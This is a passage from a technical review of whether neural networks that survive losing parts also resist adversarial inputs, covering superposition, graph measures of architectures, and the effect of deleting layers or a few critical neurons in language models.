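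Other parts of the example don't carry over to deep networks. Deleting a neuron may change the output by less than wᵢxᵢ, because self-repair may offset part of the change. A linear model also has the same slope everywhere, whereas a deep network can in principle be flat around each training image and still assign different images to different classes. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that this makes robust deep networks possible, though nothing in ordinary training favors them.

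The most important difference is that the experimenter removes neurons, while the attacker changes pixels that many neurons share. This makes it easy to change one kind of robustness without affecting the other. If we replace every hidden neuron in a trained network with 1,000 copies and divide the copies' outgoing weights by 1,000, the network gives the same output for every input, so its robust accuracy is unchanged. But losing any one copy now removes only 0.1% of the original neuron's contribution. Conversely, if we route the final score of a two-class network with high robust accuracy through one extra unit that passes the score on unchanged, its robust accuracy stays the same, but losing that unit leaves the network unable to distinguish the two classes.

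Nobody trains networks this way, so the two properties could still be correlated in practice. Dropout offers a partial check because it trains a network with some of its neurons missing. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout does not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial inputs, while training on adversarial inputs lowered the error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found that making a network easier to prune can lower its robust accuracy. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on handwritten digits, added a penalty that concentrates the layer's weights in a few directions, and kept the weights' overall size fixed. As they strengthened the penalty, they could remove more of the other directions without losing accuracy, but robust accuracy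 fell.

Concentrating a layer's amplification in fewer directions makes the layer easier to prune but also easier to attack. If a layer amplifies inputs by a factor of 1 in each of 100 directions, its squared amplification factors add up to 100. Concentrating the same total in one direction gives a factor of 10 there and 0 elsewhere. Removing the other 99 directions then leaves the layer's output unchanged, but an attacker who finds the remaining one gets ten times the effect. Barsbey and colleagues confirmed that attacks lined up with the dominant directions. They found the same decline in robust accuracy when they made whole neurons easier to prune, in convolutional networks and vision transformers (transformers that classify images), and under adversarial training.

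Unlike Model A, which spreads its evidence so widely that no feature matters much, these networks rely on a few strong parts and survive removal because they can spare the weak ones. They should therefore do badly if the strongest parts are removed first. The relation between prunability and robustness can even reverse as pruning proceeds. Barsbey and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an easily pruned one, both adversarially trained. The ordinary network had higher robust accuracy when intact, but the easily pruned one kept considerably more of its robust accuracy after heavy pruning.

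### Superposition

Superposition is one possible explanation for why trained networks might be vulnerable in the way Model A is. Here, a feature is any property the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. A layer with m units can represent at most m features in directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more, their directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, each in whichever direction pushes the reading the wrong way.

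*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this account. Without superposition, the network's output for the first feature depends on the inputs through the weights (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, c, −c, c, …), where c is small. The margin formula gives an idea of the size of the effect. If 100 features of equal length share 20 dimensions, their overlaps must average at least 0.2 (as a root mean square). If every overlap has magnitude 0.2, the sum of the absolute weights rises from 1 to 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so an attacker who can shift every input by ε can move the output about 21 times as far as without superposition. If the attacker is instead limited by the Euclidean length of the shift, the factor is only √(1 + 99 × 0.04), or about 2.2.

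In the paper's experiments, which used the second kind of limit, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. The researchers declined to speculate on how much superposition contributes to adversarial inputs in practice, since other theories explain such inputs without superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment. Their networks squeeze 100 features through 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them:

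h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU turns negative values into zero and b is a set of biases. They controlled superposition through feature density, the probability that a given feature is present in an input. When features are always present, they would interfere constantly, so the network stores few of them. When features are rare, it can pack in more. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with densities from 1.0 down to 0.1, and attacked each with shifts one tenth as long as the average input. They measured how much more reconstruction error the attack caused than in the network with a density of 1.0. Vulnerability rose with superposition, and when they repeated the original paper's attack, the two correlated at about 0.99.

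Lowering the density changes the test inputs as well as the superposition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide this effect, because rarer features leave fewer active outputs for an attacker to exploit. They also ran the test in reverse by training new networks at the same densities on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and had less superposition. This comparison keeps the test inputs the same, although adversarial training might lower superposition and vulnerability for separate reasons.

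Vulnerability rose overall but dipped when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions along one dimension. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but the margin formula may. A feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so the absolute weights sum to 2, however many features the network stores. ReLU also sets to zero the negative reading that one feature in the pair produces in the other. The amount of superposition is therefore too crude a predictor by itself, because the arrangement of the features also matters.

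Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the adversarial training and found that the resulting networks stored fewer features than ordinarily trained networks and tended to store those closest to an antipodal arrangement. In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four densities tested, while ordinary training kept every feature at the two lowest densities. This fits the idea that adversarial training moves a network away from Model A's strategy, but the set-up made the result almost inevitable. The attack's size depended on the length of the whole input, which the strong features dominate. By a rough calculation, the attack was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the attacker could erase or fake any weak feature.

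### Sufficient or necessary?

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested classification instead of reconstruction. Each input held numerical evidence for k classes, and the correct class was the one with the most evidence. The network had to pass this information through m hidden units. They could recompute the correct class after each attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct class didn't.

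The best attack from class a to class b has a simple form in this network. If W maps the inputs to the hidden units, and v_a and v_b are the directions that the network reads as evidence for the two classes, then the most effective shift is proportional to

Wᵀ(v_b − v_a).

The shift changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with v_b − v_a, including classes unrelated to the attack. PGD, which does not use this formula, produced nearly the same shifts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match).

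When the network had as many hidden units as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Robust accuracy then fell steadily as more classes had to share each unit:

| Network | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden units | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 hidden units | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

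Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Two linear models support this caution. Model A has no hidden layer and stores nothing in superposition, but a tiny shift defeats it. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s is also vulnerable, with a 99% error rate under attack. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the stronger possibility that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability in real networks, but they acknowledge that no one can yet control superposition in those networks to measure its effect on robustness.

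Image classifiers provide only indirect evidence for that possibility. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating overlapping features, on networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last layer they examined, images altered by PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images.

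Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition in vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, widening this layer from 2 units to 10 cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12. The overlaps were good predictors of which other classes an attack would affect when the layer was narrow, but poor predictors when it was wide. Robust accuracy rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while ordinary accuracy rose from about 58% to 89%. Interference at the output therefore influenced which classes an attack affected much more than whether it succeeded. The remaining weakness may come from superposition in earlier layers, or it may have another cause.

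### Does spreading a function over more units add interference?

Spreading a function over many units, such as refusal over many attention heads, plausibly protects it from ablation. If a feature lies along one hidden unit, losing that unit removes it completely, whereas if it lies equally across four, losing one removes a quarter of it. This doesn't show that spreading the function also gives an attacker more interference to exploit.

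A model that survives losing parts need not resist adversarial inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the hidden activations of its networks can be rotated without changing any output. A rotation can spread a feature from one unit across four, but it preserves the angles between features. It therefore changes the network's resilience to ablation without changing interference or adversarial robustness. Interference becomes unavoidable only when the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

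Two small studies of dropout suggest that training for ablation resilience can reduce superposition. In *superposition and dropout*, a blog post on the same kind of toy network, dropout generally led to less superposition. With two hidden units and five rare features, an ordinary network stored all five, while one with dropout never went beyond antipodal pairs. The post suggests this is because a feature spread over n units keeps all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the dropout rate. At p = 0.4, that is 60% for one unit and 8% for five, so spreading a feature makes some damage more likely, though it makes total loss less likely. The networks with dropout also reconstructed their inputs less accurately. A second post, *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, reports the same general trend, with exceptions at low dropout rates.

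If these results held in real networks and superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, dropout should offer some protection. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that it gave image classifiers no significant protection. Either dropout does not reduce superposition enough in such networks, or something else makes them vulnerable. Neither blog post tested adversarial inputs, so any link from dropout through superposition to adversarial robustness is an inference.

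## Do graph measures of an architecture predict its accuracy under attack?

Graph measures can predict some of the differences in accuracy under attack, but only among networks of the same type, and those differences are usually small. Like connectivity, these measures are the same for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one with identical wiring, but they could still help engineers choose between designs before training them. The studies are early and small, and two seem to conflict on whether denser wiring helps. Other researchers have built graphs from a network's trained weights and its response to one image. These graphs depend on training, but they have been more useful for studying individual images than for identifying the safer model.

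### Density, path length, entropy and curvature

One measure, density, is the number of links in a graph divided by the number of possible links. Another, average path length, is the number of links on the shortest path between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.

Topological entropy is

H = log λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. λ describes how fast the number of possible routes grows as the routes get longer. If every node has k links, each extra step multiplies the number of routes by k, so λ = k and H = log k. In other graphs, λ lies between the average number of links per node and the largest. Unless a graph has strong hubs, its entropy is therefore close to the logarithm of its average number of links.

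Entropy is therefore closely related to the percolation threshold. In Cohen and colleagues' formula, a randomly wired graph in which every node has k links has a threshold of 1 − 1/(k − 1), so ranking such graphs by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by threshold.

Ollivier-Ricci curvature describes a single link. Take two linked nodes, u and v, and spread a kilogram of sand evenly over the neighbours of u. Then move the sand until it lies evenly over the neighbours of v. If W is the smallest average distance that the sand must travel and d is the distance between u and v, the curvature of the link is

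κ = 1 − W/d.

If five nodes all link to one another, any two of them share three of their four neighbours. Only a quarter of the sand has to move, by one step, so W = 0.25 and κ = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If u and v each have four neighbours but the link between them is the only connection between two clusters, much of the sand must cross that link. W then rises to 2 and κ falls to 1 − 2 = −1, so negative curvature indicates a bottleneck.

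Researchers have used entropy and curvature to study cancer cells, brains and financial markets. In that work, robustness means how quickly a system returns to its normal state after a random disturbance, and by the fluctuation theorem, it increases with entropy. An image classifier processes each image in a single pass, so it has no normal state to return to, and an adversarial input is not a random disturbance. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether these measures predict robust accuracy.

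### Ranking networks before training

Waqas, Rasool and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Robustness of Neural Networks through Graph Measures*, turned 81 random graphs into 187 image classifiers. They chose 53 of the graphs, each with 64 nodes, from 2.3 million candidates to cover a wide range of path lengths and clustering. In these graphs, a node represents a set of units repeated in every layer, and a link lets two sets exchange information between one layer and the next. From each graph they built a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a ResNet-18, which is a convolutional network with skip connections. They used the other 28 graphs to decide how to connect the layers of additional convolutional networks. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), and attacked them with FGSM and PGD.

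They propose to find robust networks by computing entropy and curvature for every candidate graph, training only the few with the highest values and keeping whichever does best under attack. The evidence in this first paper consists of plots with cut-offs (entropy above 3.5 and curvature above 700) and no correlation coefficients. It does list results for the six perceptrons that rank highest on both measures, under an FGSM attack that shifts each pixel by 0.3:

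| Entropy | Curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 1,836 | 21.33% |
| 4.03 | 1,578 | 21.40% |
| 3.95 | 1,365 | 21.23% |
| 3.83 | 1,154 | 21.14% |
| 3.72 | 951 | 21.03% |
| 3.70 | 884 | 20.99% |

The ranking is accurate except that the first two are out of order, and according to the paper all six beat every other perceptron. But using the ranking gains little, because the best and worst of the 53 perceptrons differ by only 1.68 percentage points. Adversarial training had a far larger effect in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment.

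The two measures also seem to pick out little more than the densest graphs. An entropy of 3.5 means that λ is about 33, so a typical node links to roughly half of the other 63. At 4.10, λ is about 60 and the graph is almost complete. Both of the group's papers describe the graphs as directed and acyclic, but every eigenvalue of such a graph is zero, so the entropies must come from an undirected version. The formula caps the curvature of a single link at 1, so the curvature values must be totals over all links, and these grow with the number of links. A complete graph gives the standard network with no links missing, so the search comes close to selecting the standard design.

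One detail does favour the method. The dense perceptrons were the most accurate networks under attack but not on unaltered images, where the best network had an entropy of only 2.2. Their advantage therefore can't be a by-product of higher ordinary accuracy. Another group of networks, built from graphs in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, all had about the same accuracy under attack, so there were no real differences for the method to rank.

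*Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks* (Waqas, Farooq and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, reports correlations from a revised design with 54 graphs and 216 networks. It adds the full ImageNet dataset (1,000 classes) and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small change to the image that flips the network's answer, without a fixed limit on the size of the change. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, entropy correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on unaltered images, 0.69 with accuracy under PGD and 0.85 with accuracy under CW. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, the correlations were 0.39 under PGD and 0.40 under CW. On CIFAR-10, neither correlation was statistically significant.

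Ordinary accuracy partly explains the ImageNet results. If entropy affected accuracy under attack only by raising accuracy in general, the correlation between entropy and accuracy under attack could not exceed 0.73. The PGD correlation is within that limit, but the CW correlation exceeds it. This is the best sign in the paper that wiring matters to robustness apart from its effect on ordinary accuracy, although it rests on 54 networks, each trained only once.

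Waqas and colleagues conclude that the relation gets stronger as tasks and networks get larger, but they also changed the attack from one dataset to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, PGD could shift each pixel by 0.008 on the CIFAR datasets, 0.002 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.001 on ImageNet. The ImageNet limit is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The attack's step size was nearly eight times the ImageNet limit, so every step pushed pixels to the edge of the permitted range instead of to values within it. The networks might rank differently under a better attack.

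The same data reveal a more basic limit. The researchers built both perceptrons and convolutional networks from the same 54 graphs and tested both on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Spread between graphs, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 66.3% | 33.6% | ±0.6 points |
| Convolutional network | 84.2% | 8.1% | ±1.4 points |

Each perceptron has the same graph entropy and curvature as its convolutional counterpart, but the two types differ in accuracy under attack by 25 points. Measures of the graph alone cannot explain that gap, which is many times larger than the differences in accuracy between graphs.

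### Does denser wiring help or hurt?

*Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks* (Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer, 2021) seems to contradict the finding that dense networks do best. The researchers generated 100 graphs with a standard small-world method, which links each node to its near neighbours on a ring and then redirects each link at random with a set probability (here 50% to 90%). Each graph served as the hidden part of a classifier for handwritten digits. They trained every network six times from different kinds of starting weights and averaged the six results, so the 600 models gave about 100 data points for the correlations.

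The models faced two attacks. One was FGSM with a shift of 0.1. The other was a one-pixel attack, which may change a single pixel as much as it likes. Because the one-pixel attack is slow, the researchers ran it on only 100 images per model. These are the main rank correlations in their results table:

| Graph property | Error under FGSM | Average FGSM shift needed to fool the model | Error under one-pixel attack |
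|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.32 | −0.17 | 0.29 |
| Number of parameters | −0.16 | 0.43 | −0.58 |
| Average path length | −0.15 | −0.30 | not given |

According to the table, denser networks made more errors under both attacks, while networks with more parameters made fewer. The path length results conflict. Networks with longer paths made slightly fewer errors at a fixed shift, but on average it took a smaller shift to fool them.

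The paper's text reverses three of these signs, all for correlations with the error rate. It gives −0.26 for density and FGSM error, 0.16 for parameters and FGSM error, and 0.55 for parameters and one-pixel error. The signs for measures other than the error rate agree with the table. The most likely explanation is that the numbers in the text are correlations with accuracy under attack, mislabelled as error. The abstract and conclusion support this reading, since both associate higher density with lower robustness.

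Denser networks were easier to fool here but harder to fool in the study by Waqas and colleagues, probably because density reflects something different in each study. Waqas and colleagues fixed the number of nodes at 64 in most of their graphs, so a denser graph had more links. Most of Ben Amor and colleagues' graphs seem to link each node to about four others, however many nodes there are, so a graph with 250 nodes has a density of 1.6% and one with 500 nodes has a density of 0.8%. Their denser networks were therefore mostly the smaller ones, and the correlation may only mean that smaller networks are easier to fool.

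The parameter count is a poor measure of wiring too. Each neuron with no incoming link from another neuron receives all 784 pixels through 784 weights. A graph of 250 to 500 nodes with four neighbours each has only 500 to 1,000 links between neurons, out of 50,000 to 91,000 parameters. The correlation of −0.58, the largest for any error rate in the table, therefore mainly reflects how many neurons receive the image directly.

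A second experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. The researchers repeatedly deleted random links between the hidden neurons of one fully connected network, keeping the number of neurons fixed and retraining after each of 20 cuts. This time, higher density went with higher robustness. Density correlated at 0.66 with the FGSM shift needed to fool the network and at −0.62 with one-pixel error. So in both studies, denser wiring went with higher robustness when the number of neurons was fixed. But 20 stages of a single network are weak evidence, and Ben Amor and colleagues warn that their results contain inconsistencies and cover too few networks for strong conclusions.

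### Comparing designs of equal size

A much larger dataset gives the best evidence that wiring matters apart from size. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked every network in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection for research on automated network design. Each network repeats a small module, called a cell, with four nodes and six links. Each link performs one of five operations: a large convolution, a small convolution, averaging, passing the input on unchanged, or passing nothing on. The 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations produce 6,466 distinct networks.

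Jung and colleagues picked out the 408 designs with exactly two large convolutions and no small ones, which all have the same number of parameters. The designs' average accuracy across the attacks ranged from 21% to 40%. The order of the operations mattered most. The majority of the 20 best designs placed their two convolutions one after the other, and none had a convolution on the direct link from the cell's input to its output.

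Ordinary accuracy does not fully explain accuracy under attack in this dataset either. When the researchers searched for the design with the highest ordinary accuracy, their best search method found networks that averaged 94.65% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Under a strengthened form of PGD with a limit of 1/255, those networks scored 18.74%, while the best design in the collection for that attack scored 54.02%.

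Graph measures can predict some of this variation. Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features*, described each cell by how often it uses each operation, how many links its nodes have, and the shortest and longest paths from input to output. They computed the paths and link counts separately for different sets of operations, which distinguishes a path made only of convolutions from one that only copies its input. They then fitted a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to up to 1,024 networks whose robust accuracy they already knew. Under stronger attacks, the graph features ranked the networks better than "zero-cost proxies", scores computed from an untrained network and a small batch of data. Combining both with a plain list of the cell's operations worked best on every robustness task.

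Graph measures succeed here, but the result is more limited than a universal score such as entropy would offer, because the predictor needs examples of networks that someone has already trained and attacked. Kadlecová and colleagues also found that the features that best predict ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 differ between collections of architectures, and they expect limited transfer from one collection to another. Their strongest attack had a perturbation limit of only 1/255. They also note that robust accuracy correlates highly with ordinary accuracy across the collection, so part of the success comes from predicting which networks are good in general.

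All the networks in these two studies had ordinary training, and different designs may do best when engineers train for robustness. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* finds that adding parameters does not necessarily help adversarially trained networks. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) provides the same 6,466 designs after adversarial training, so researchers could use it to check whether the best designs change. Four-node cells leave little room for entropy or curvature to vary, so a fair test of those measures would also need larger graphs.

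No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replicated the correlations reported by Waqas and colleagues or by Ben Amor and colleagues. Nobody appears to have published both a percolation threshold and a robust accuracy for the same set of models. Recent work on curvature has turned to other questions. For example, *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) computes curvature on graphs of a model's internal representations and relates it to accuracy on unfamiliar data, not adversarial inputs.

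### Bottlenecks for individual images

*Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature* (Tan, Sia and colleagues, 2024) computes curvature on a trained network's graph for one image at a time, so the measure depends on training. It first removes the outgoing links of inactive neurons. After adjusting for negative weights, it sets each remaining link's length to one divided by its weight, so strong connections are short. A link with negative curvature is a bottleneck that the network relies on heavily to process that image.

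Tan and colleagues hypothesize that a classifier is easier to fool on images that depend on many bottlenecks. If so, adversarial robustness would be related to ablation resilience, at least for individual images, because removing a bottleneck should do more damage than removing a link with many alternatives. They did not remove any links to check this.

They tested seven small networks on handwritten digits. For each network, they grouped images by the largest shift that PGD could apply without changing the answer, and gave each group a bottleneck score, which is higher when more links have negative curvature. The table shows the scores for two of these groups, with each network's robust accuracy:

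| Network | Training | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Score, images that withstand 0.03 | Score, images that withstand 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Ordinary | 0.5% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Two layers | Weight decay | 17.5% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Two layers | Adversarial | 68.5% | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Four layers | Ordinary | 0.7% | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Four layers | Weight decay | 10.9% | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| Four layers | Adversarial | 69.2% | 1.55 | 1.55 |
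| Convolutional | Ordinary | 40.9% | 3.60 | 3.73 |

Within the four fully connected networks trained normally or with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the images that withstand larger shifts have fewer bottlenecks. The scores barely change in the two adversarially trained networks and rise slightly in the convolutional one, although the paper says the same trend holds for every network. Tan and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers behave differently because they have few links per neuron.

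The network with the fewest bottlenecks was one of the easiest to fool, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis needs. Adversarial training raised the two-layer network's robust accuracy from 0.5% to 68.5%, but also raised its bottleneck scores. The four-layer networks follow the same pattern. Leaving aside the convolutional network, the adversarially trained networks had scores between 1.26 and 1.57 across all the shifts that Tan and colleagues tested, and the ones with ordinary training had scores between 0.91 and 1.23.

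The paper's evaluation section calls the finding "orthogonal to the overall NN robustness", but its conclusion states that more robust networks have fewer bottlenecks. The results support only the first statement. Adversarial training made networks robust without reducing their bottlenecks, which also casts doubt on the proposal to improve robustness by penalising bottlenecks during training.

Even the trend within networks may have a simpler cause, which is the margin by which the network classifies each image. An image with a wide margin is harder to flip, and the activity it produces may also spread over more links. Tan and colleagues did not compare curvature with the network's confidence, which takes much less computation. The images that withstand larger shifts are also unusual. In the two-layer network with ordinary training, only about 50 of the 10,000 test images withstand a shift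 of 0.1.

### Do adversarial inputs use neglected links?

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, also build a separate graph for each image, but they look at weak links instead of bottlenecks. Since pruning can remove most links without loss of accuracy, Goibert and colleagues infer that ordinary images depend on a few "highway" links, and suggest that adversarial inputs exploit the rest. They call a link under-optimised if its weight grew little in size during training, that is, if

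|final weight| − |initial weight|

is among the lowest in its layer.

For each image, they keep only the under-optimised links and define each link's strength as the size of its weight multiplied by the activation it carries. They then add the links to an empty graph one by one, from strongest to weakest, and record when connected pieces appear and merge. This is much like the growth of clusters in percolation, except that the order depends on the image. The record, called a persistence diagram, serves as a fingerprint of how the image's signal spreads through the under-optimised links.

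The fingerprints differ enough to detect many adversarial inputs. Goibert and colleagues trained a detector on ordinary images alone and measured how well it separated them from adversarial ones. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a ResNet trained on photographs of house numbers and attacked with PGD, the AUC was 0.873. Two established detectors, which use unusual activations but no graph, reached 0.776 and 0.712.

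The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, where all three detectors did about equally well. On CIFAR-100, the graph method beat its closest rival under PGD, but both were almost useless against the CW attack and against an attack that uses only the model's answers. The researchers did not have the CIFAR-100 network's initial weights, so they selected links with small final weights instead. The attacks tried to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for an image that fools both.

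Two further results support the idea that under-optimised links matter. On CIFAR-10, detection worked better with these links than with well-optimised ones, and it worked almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on ordinary ones. However, a link can help reveal an attack without causing it to succeed. Changing the pixels alters activations throughout the network, and the alterations may be easier to detect where ordinary images produce little activity. Testing whether the links cause the vulnerability requires removing them.

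Goibert and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that removal would help. In a network with ReLU units, the effect of a tiny change in one pixel on one output is

the sum, over all active paths from that pixel to that output, of the product of the weights along each path.

Pruning paths could make a network harder or easier to fool. It leaves fewer terms in the sum, and if the sum shrinks as a result, an attacker gains less from changing each pixel. In that case, the spare paths that keep a network connected under ablation would also help an attacker, and the two kinds of robustness would tend to conflict. But the terms can be positive or negative, so deleting a path that was cancelling out another makes the sum larger and lets the attacker gain more from each pixel.

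Goibert and colleagues pruned the under-optimised links of one small digit classifier to different degrees and attacked each version with PGD. Moderate pruning seemed to make the classifier more robust, and removing about 67% of the links worked best. They present this as an illustration and leave a proper study of pruning and robustness to future work.

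## What happens to a language model when parts are removed?

A language model usually keeps working when parts are removed, but losing a few particular ones can destroy it. Researchers have deleted whole layers from the middle of a model and found that it still predicted mostly the same words, yet zeroing three neurons in a model with 72 billion weights left it unable to answer a single question on seven benchmarks. Networks with hubs also withstand random removal better than targeted removal. In a language model, though, a part's importance depends not only on its links but also on the size of its signal and what later layers do with it. The studies in this area measure the damage from removing parts and do not test adversarial inputs.

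### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. In eight of them (four GPT-2 and four Pythia models), they deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, without retraining. A layer here is a whole block of attention and MLP, and when it is deleted the residual stream passes through unchanged.

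The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Middle layers were the least sensitive, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Image classifiers with skip connections also tolerate the loss of a layer, while those without them do not. But skip connections let information bypass any missing layer, so they cannot explain why the first layer matters so much more than the others.

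Lad and colleagues propose that the answer lies in what layers do at different depths:

| Stage | Depth | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combining tokens into words and names | Attention heads focus on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Working out meaning in context | Word senses become easier to read from the residual stream |
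| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turning features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Removing poor candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common |

On this account, the first layer extends the step that turns tokens into vectors, and everything later depends on its output. Without this layer, the model spreads its probability over a great many tokens. In the third stage, many neurons contribute to the same prediction, so losing one layer matters less. Later layers may also compensate for the missing one. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis with approximate boundaries, and several stages may overlap within one layer.

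Predicting the next token is also a lenient test of a pruned model. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer can sharply reduce scores in mathematics and coding, while summarisation stays largely stable. The layers that cause these drops differ between model families. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses questions that a model could answer before pruning, both in its own words and as multiple choice. After pruning, the model often still picked the right option but could no longer produce the answer without the options.

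Small errors can add up over a long answer. If a damaged model agrees with the original on 95% of tokens, and the disagreements are independent, it has a 0.6% chance of reproducing a 100-token answer exactly. Many of the changed tokens would be harmless, but one wrong digit can spoil a calculation. The same model may therefore look resilient on one task and fragile on another.

### A handful of critical neurons

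In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would cripple a model. They first added random noise to the token vectors of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

They ran this search on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. In 15 of them, ten or fewer neurons were enough. The table shows five of the models, with perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles:

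| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.76 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would result in a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B did far worse because it put almost all of its probability on wrong tokens. When asked for the capital of France, it printed a row of backslashes. It scored zero on all seven benchmarks, as did two other models of about the same size. Some of these benchmarks are multiple choice, where guessing would earn some points, so the models were no longer giving valid answers.

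The results vary more than the paper's summary suggests. Perplexity rose by about three orders of magnitude in the 72-billion-weight model. The summary gives that model a rise of 20 orders, which is the figure for Gemma-7B. Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity rose less than a hundredfold even with 1,000 neurons zeroed. Vulnerability doesn't follow size, since zeroing three neurons was enough to disrupt both the smallest and largest Qwen models.

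Most of the critical neurons are in the down-projections of the first and last layers. The down-projection is the final step of the MLP and compresses its activations to the width of the residual stream. A "neuron" there appears to be one of the numbers that the layer adds to the stream. Qin and colleagues count 1.1 billion neurons in the largest model, so they must include far more than the MLP neurons that Li and Subramani counted. In three small models, zeroing the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in other parts of the MLP, or in the attention layers, never raised perplexity above 500.

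Critical neurons can also occur in an earlier MLP step, the gate projection. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested two models that answer questions about images. Zeroing five neurons in this step destroyed LLaVA-1.5-7B's ability to write text. Causing the same failure in InstructBLIP, which is about the same size, required zeroing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object in the picture.

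Part of that difference may come from how the researchers searched for critical neurons. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, but ranked InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by the gradient. In Qin and colleagues' three largest models, ranking neurons by activation size or by gradient size did not find the critical ones, even after 1,000 removals. Any count of critical neurons is therefore an upper limit, as with targeted removal in other networks.

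### Four neurons that back one another up

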